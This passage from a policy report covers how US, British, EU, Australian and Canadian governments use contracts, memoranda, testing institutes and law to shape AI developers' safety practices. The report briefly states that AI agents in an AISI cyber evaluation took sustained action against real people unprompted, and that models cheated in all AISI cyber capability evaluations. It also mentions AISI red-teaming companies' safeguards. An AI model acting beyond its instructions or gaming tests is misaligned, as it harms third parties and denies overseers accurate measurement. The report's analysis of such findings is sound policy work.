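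Nvidia's principle makes sense for a clause about protecting data, because a company that never receives an agency's files can hardly leak them. A clause about dangerous capabilities needs the opposite principle, because the developer is usually the only company that can test the bare model, change its training or guard the master copy. If a cloud company runs a licensed model on its own servers and the developer never sees the prompts, the developer may not count as a subcontractor. The October clause could then bind the cloud company but not the developer.

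GSA accepted the same limit when it wrote the rules on replacing models, evidently not expecting resellers to control the developers behind them. If the underlying developer retires a model, a contractor that only resells it must pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor, but does not have to secure the full evaluation period.

Safety requirements are harder to apply to open models. The October text lets contractors leave out the foreign-control terms for a model whose developer has published everything, including its training data, but not for one whose developer has published only the weights. A testing condition without a similar exception would shut many open models out of government, but the exception would let agencies buy a powerful, untested model that anyone could download. Will reported that White House officials had decided to review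 only closed models for security risks, at least for now.

### Why a testing requirement had no way in

GSA's internal limits on adding regulations help explain the gap. In the memorandum that authorises its class deviations, GSA (2026) instructs staff to minimise regulations that don't rest on a statute or executive order, unless they are essential to sound procurement or match the new FAR text. A deviation may add language that an executive order or an OMB memorandum requires. GSA could cite M-25-22 for its preference for American AI and Executive Order 14319 for neutrality. It had no similar authority for a dangerous-capability test, because Executive Order 14409 made testing voluntary and attached no contract condition to it.

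An official could have argued that sound procurement requires testing models for dangerous capabilities. That argument would have been weaker in March, before the White House adopted a testing scheme, than it is now.

The same regulations bar GSA from requiring a contractor's certification unless a federal statute allows it. That rules out the simplest way to enforce a testing requirement under the False Claims Act. GSA can still ask for documents, and Wiley lists subcontractors' attestations among the ways to show compliance with the October clause. Congress could remove the obstacle with one sentence of legislation allowing GSA to require developers to certify that CAISI has tested a model.

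GSA also faced little public pressure over safety requirements. The comments that drew press attention were about liability, open models, data and neutrality. The neutrality principles were one of the main concerns in a joint letter from the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups. Groups that might have asked for safety tests were busy trying to remove a political requirement, which is modest evidence for the second complaint.

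### The administration's reasons and its critics

The administration defends the neutrality order by arguing that officials should not buy a model that puts ideology ahead of accuracy. The concern for accuracy is hard to dispute, because an agency that uses a chatbot to look up the law needs correct answers, as would any sensible private buyer. The October text keeps this part by requiring contractors to use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity and admit uncertainty. GSA said it revised the terms to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify contractors' duties and make the terms workable for commercial vendors.

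Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, collected reactions to the result. The title quotes Tillipman's response to the near disappearance of the phrase "unbiased AI principles". She thought the cuts showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually", though GSA's options were limited while the executive order stood. Contractors must still, on request, supply documents and testing methods tied to the principles.

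Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, agreed that agencies should test models for bias, but objected to putting bias in the same sentence as "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that officials could use to reject whatever they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected the shorter version to do much less harm, but thought an official could still use it to "force the hand of a vendor". Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said that some remaining terms could discourage technology companies from selling to government.

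The March draft let agencies keep their benchmarks secret. A good reason for secrecy, which Tillipman accepts for the NSA's hacking tests, is that developers could otherwise tailor their models to the questions. But outsiders can usually tell whether a model broke into a computer, while there is no comparable fact about whether an answer is ideological.

The neutrality rules did not replace a dangerous-capability test in civilian contracts, because the 2024 guidance had no general requirement for one. They did take up much of the argument over the clause, and in March they had firmer legal protection than the warning about weakened guardrails. The clearest displacement of safety rules happened in January 2025, when Trump rescinded an order that did not depend on government purchasing.

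### Conditions on the company

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) more bluntly orders an end to contracts with firms at odds with its AI policies. The best argument for this is the one officials used against Anthropic, that a government should not depend on a supplier that may withhold help in a crisis. But deciding whether a firm is at odds with a policy leaves more to officials' judgement than a contract term, which a company can read and then accept or refuse.

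In the decision model, the direction in NSPM-11 is closer to a requirement for weight security than to one for neutral answers, because a vendor can build a neutral chatbot for the government alone but cannot so easily agree with the government in only part of its business. The direction's main effect on safety practices will depend on whether the administration's AI policies include any such practices.

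### A fast channel for whichever policy is in force

The history of the clause supports Tillipman's claim that an administration can write AI policy into contracts without Congress. GSA went from a first draft to a mandatory clause in about seven and a half months, compared with more than five years for CMMC. Contracting officers could use the October text before its effective date and add it to existing contracts at their discretion. GSA also planned to add it to the Schedule on 6 November. GSA had hoped to finish by April, though, and had to give up its most aggressive terms.

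The claim about subcontractors is less well supported. The Energy Department's clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, but GSA's final clause may not reach the model's developer. An agency can write a flowdown clause into a contract in a few days, but suppliers have to be willing to sign it.

The government's priorities for AI contracts have changed with each set of officials. OMB emphasised rights and incidents in 2024 and American AI in April 2025. Trump's order added neutrality that July, and in March 2026 GSA asked vendors to allow any lawful use. One of GSA's March terms would have made later changes even easier by requiring contractors, on request, to follow as far as possible any OMB directive on AI issued during the contract. A new administration could then have changed vendors' duties by memorandum, for better or worse, without renegotiating.

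Data protection is the subject that has lasted, from OMB's 2025 guidance through all three versions of the clause. Vendors already promise most of it to their business customers, so promising it to the government adds little burden. Dangerous-capability tests are not backed by similar commercial commitments.

GSA still has to put the October clause through formal rulemaking, including another round of public comment. Supporters of testing could ask GSA to strengthen the existing right to test for safety by adding a fixed schedule, a named tester such as CAISI, and a consequence for failure. They would also need GSA to extend the clause to developers that never handle government data, the change that industry opposed most strongly.

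## Agreements between AI developers and the UK, the EU and other allies

The US government has more to spend on AI than any of its allies, but its civilian contracts still do not require a dangerous-capability test. Allied governments have less influence as buyers, since most leading developers are American companies that sell them relatively little. Britain has nonetheless been testing unreleased models since 2024 under voluntary arrangements separate from its purchases, while the EU imposes requirements on developers by law.

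### Britain's memoranda

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two sides intend to do, usually without legal force. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published four memoranda with AI developers in 2025. All four mention the AI Security Institute (AISI), the part of DSIT that tests frontier models.

| Developer | Published | Terms on safety or security | Other main subjects |
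|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14 February 2025 | Continued research with AISI on capabilities and security risks | Online public services, supply chains |
| Cohere | 16 June 2025 | Possible research with AISI | Public-sector tools, fellowships, defence |
| OpenAI | 21 July 2025 | Possible information-sharing programme with AISI | Data centres, public-sector use |
| Google DeepMind | 11 December 2025 | Priority access for AISI to frontier models, joint research | Science, education, a possible Gemini for Government offer |

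Most of the safety terms are loose. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides "may" expand OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI, and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) has similar wording on research. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) commits the parties only to continue work they had already begun. Google makes the firmest promise, which is to provide priority technical access. No developer agreed in these documents to run a particular test, report incidents, protect its model weights or publish a safety framework.

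All four agreements are voluntary and non-binding, and leave future purchasing decisions open. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the most explicit on this point. It runs for 36 months, involves no money, and "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition for government work. An official who gave Google extra marks for letting AISI test Gemini would contradict that text.

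The separation makes sense because a large developer should not be able to win contracts by doing favours for another part of the government, and a small bidder may have no model that AISI would want to test. But it means that the government cannot use the memoranda to choose between bidders. DSIT could still write a testing requirement into a tender and apply it to every bidder.

Sales have followed cooperation anyway. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for the government website GOV.UK, starting with advice on finding work, and Anthropic says the project builds on its memorandum. OpenAI's GPT-4o was already running in Consult, a government tool that sorts public responses to consultations, when OpenAI signed its own memorandum. DSIT calculates that Consult has saved £200,000 and 2,418 staff hours over three consultations. These are savings rather than payments to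 OpenAI, but they suggest that some of the government's AI projects are still too small to persuade a company to rebuild its security.

### How AISI got access to unreleased models

The UK government set up AISI in November 2023, and within three months AISI had begun testing models before release. AISI lists pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December, both done with its American counterpart. Anthropic signed its memorandum about two months after those tests, and OpenAI signed seven months after. The memoranda therefore can't explain the access, and British purchasing is an even less likely cause.

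A better explanation for developers' cooperation is that AISI has resources and expertise they want. AISI says it has £66 million a year, several times CAISI's budget, and priority use of more than £1.5 billion of public computing. Its staff, who include people from the national security community, test companies' safeguards by attacking them, for free. In return, they see models early and learn how the companies develop them.

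Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities and led to mitigations. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Both the institute and the companies have an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success, though the finding that no company's safeguards held reflects poorly on the companies. The best-known quick repair, which OpenAI made within one business day, followed a report from CAISI rather than AISI.

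These repairs achieve a better outcome than most contract conditions could, because they reach everyone who uses the model. The developer mainly spends staff time and perhaps accepts a short delay, so the cost (C in the decision model) is low and the government doesn't need to offer much in return.

AISI has less influence over costly practices. In October 2026 it set out the technical practices it considers most urgent as risks emerge earlier, during AI development. But AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements". It hopes agreed best practice will later inform formal standards. A developer that found a practice too expensive could decline to adopt it and keep the partnership.

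### The American interruption

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The stated aim was to make US systems secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that the request applied "because they're American companies".

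Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test the new models, which made this the second time in a month that Anthropic had held one back. On 12 October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the administration had dropped the request.

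The interruption lasted 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). That is short, but long enough to miss a launch. AISI cannot compel a company to share a model unless Parliament passes a law allowing it.

A purchase contract might have protected the access in this case, because the White House made a request, and a developer with a binding duty to AISI could have cited its contract as a reason to refuse. A contract would not have helped against the June export controls, which barred Anthropic from giving its latest models to any foreign national. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. The US government can therefore overrule an American developer that makes an agreement with an ally, and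 the ally's business may be worth much less to the developer than Washington's goodwill.

During an AISI cyber evaluation that summer, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people and organisations without being told to. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls and resumed most work around the start of October. If British departments had been allowed to buy only models that had passed those tests, the pause would have delayed their purchases, so a purchasing rule that names one tester needs a fallback.

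### A British proposal to link testing with buying

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to support government procurement, mainly by setting requirements for the firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that met them. Public bodies would have a list of trusted evaluators, and certification would help the firms win private work.

This is close to what happened with green buildings in California, where private builders could hire professionals who had trained to meet public demand. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put Britain's existing assurance industry at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. The government has committed £11 million to an innovation fund to help the industry grow. It thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion by 2030 with the right support, but that figure is an ambition and deserves some scepticism.

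The proposal would do more to increase the supply of testers than to widen their access to models. A certified British firm could examine a product that a hospital or power company is about to install, but it would need the developer's permission, as AISI does now, to test the underlying model without its safeguards. The proposers acknowledge that it would also take AISI beyond its present remit as a research body.

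### European law and European buying

EU law already requires much of what American reformers hope to get through contracts. Under the AI Act, developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, wherever the company is based. All four Pentagon contractors have signed at least part of the code of practice, which covers the same obligations.

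The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, a power that AISI lacks. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of turnover in 2026 would be at least about $1 billion, twice what it had expected to earn in a year from the entire public sector. Actual fines rarely reach the maximum, but no government can make a comparable threat through its purchasing.

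A company cannot secure a model's weights for Europe alone, so the European duty to secure them protects every customer unless the company keeps the model out of Europe. A government that later wrote the same condition into a contract could take little credit for that protection.

European public bodies have asked for narrower terms when buying AI. In March 2025, a group of public buyers backed by the European Commission published updated model contract clauses for AI. The clauses are voluntary and follow the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, with terms on risk management, documentation and human oversight. They mainly concern the system that the public body will use, such as software that sorts benefit claims. Like the Biden-era OMB guidance, they do little about what the underlying model could do when others use it.

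European governments also want to buy from European companies. The Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encourages public bodies to "buy European", especially open-source products. The case for this is stronger after a year in which Washington withdrew two American models from foreign customers at short notice. But a preference for European suppliers is hard to combine with safety conditions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them from the EU. They were American, Canadian, South Korean and Emirati, apart from Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American owner. France's Mistral, the best-known European developer, had signed the code of practice but was not on the list.

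A strict European preference would therefore have excluded every company on METR's list. But a company may have good safety rules that it doesn't publish, and the Act binds Mistral as much as OpenAI. The greater problem is weak bargaining power, because a buyer that will consider only one or two suppliers cannot credibly threaten to go elsewhere over a missing test, and a government trying to build up a national champion will hesitate to burden it.

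The preference does help in one way, by giving buyers more influence. Public contracts are a larger share of a small company's income, so a European developer has more to lose than Anthropic by refusing a condition. Buyers of open models should use that influence before release, because a developer cannot recall weights that anyone can download. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for open protein models, but that later fine-tuning might undo it.

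### Australia and Canada

Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, signed on 1 April 2026, resembles the British ones. It is a statement of intent with no legal effect, and it provides no preferential treatment in procurement (Australian Government, 2026). Its safety section provides for technical exchanges with bodies including Australia's AI Safety Institute, to build a shared understanding of emerging capabilities and risks. Australia was still setting up the institute in late May, when it signed a separate agreement with Britain to share information and testing methods, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

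Anthropic's agreement with Australia is worded more firmly where Australia controls something that Anthropic needs. Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations for data centres, which ministers can influence because data centres need land and power. On AI safety research with Australian universities, the company promised to "explore opportunities". Neither commitment is enforceable, but the difference in wording probably reflects what each side had to offer.

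Canada and Britain both signed memoranda with the Toronto-based developer Cohere during a round of cooperation on defence and innovation, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. Cohere is one of the twelve companies on METR's list, so preferring a domestic supplier conflicts less with safety in Canada than in the EU.

Canada's arrangements on frontier risk are mostly with other governments. In October 2026 it renewed its partnership with Britain, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers information on frontier risks, coordinated evaluations, technical standards and possible staff exchanges. A country whose institute has little access to American models can learn a good deal this way from one that has more, if the developers allow their results to be shared.

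### Purchase, sites, expertise and law

| Lever | Example | Effect on developers' safety practices |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | GOV.UK assistant | None promised in the UK memoranda, which set purchasing aside |
| Public data, computing and sites | UK AI Growth Zones; Australian data centres | Local rules for data centres, with no published terms on models |
| Technical help from a testing institute | AISI | Early access and repairs, open to interruption |
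| Law | EU AI Act | Duties to evaluate, report incidents and secure models |

Governments have barely used access to data and sites to influence developers' safety practices. DSIT and Google DeepMind agreed to identify public datasets worth preparing for AI, in fields such as fusion energy, and OpenAI may take part in Britain's AI Growth Zones, which are areas set aside for data centres. Governments could attach safety conditions to either kind of access. For example, a government that supplies a rare dataset might ask to see test results for the model trained on it. Site conditions would do little to secure model weights, since they would protect only the copies stored there.

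Technical help has the best record of the voluntary approaches, and it costs the government far less than a large contract. Law has the widest reach, but the EU took years to write its legislation, and a law needs a regulator able to enforce it. These governments have hardly tried using purchasing to get dangerous-capability tests, so the limited results so far are weak evidence that it would fail. The small sums involved are a better reason to doubt that it would work.

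### One standard for several buyers

Smaller buyers could in principle combine their demand. As an invented example, suppose that better security for its model weights would cost a developer a net $150 million a year, and that each of five allied governments is worth $50 million a year to it. The developer will refuse a government that asks alone, but it should accept if all five insist on the same condition, because it would otherwise lose $250 million a year.

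The governments could sign separate contracts as long as they used the same wording. If two of the five settled for protection of only the copies on their own servers, the developer could satisfy those two cheaply. The other three contracts would then be worth $150 million, which only just covers the cost of the stronger protection. A single government that accepts a weaker clause, perhaps to please a vendor or to get a model sooner, can leave the others without that protection.

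The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has come closest to producing a common standard. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. AISI (2026) reported in July that the network had finished its first guidance on best practice in testing, which coincided with a meeting in Seoul. Guidance of this kind helps institutes test well, but it does not advise governments to buy only tested models.

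The members also share tools and results. Several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026, and Britain issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany in June. But institutes still use different tests. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the lack of standardisation between AISI and CAISI while still submitting their models. The complaint is fair, because running several versions of a test multiplies the cost without a matching gain in safety. Governments could address it by accepting one another's results, so that a model tested in London would not need a second test in Canberra.

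Agreeing on a pass mark would be much harder. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score may not measure what the parties to a contract assume it does. For now, it would be safer for contracts to require a competent test and a published response to the findings than to set a pass mark.

Industrial policy also makes agreement harder. Britain, Canada and the EU each want public contracts to support their own companies, and a shared rule could favour the country whose developers already met it. Incident reporting may be the easiest place to start. EU law already requires it, and The Straits Times reported that President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. A shared form would add little work for companies that must report anyway.

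Any allied standard that requires tests before release also depends on the US government, which showed in September that it can hold up American developers' cooperation with foreign testers. Allies could test models after release without its consent, as any customer can, but any flaws they found would already have reached the public.
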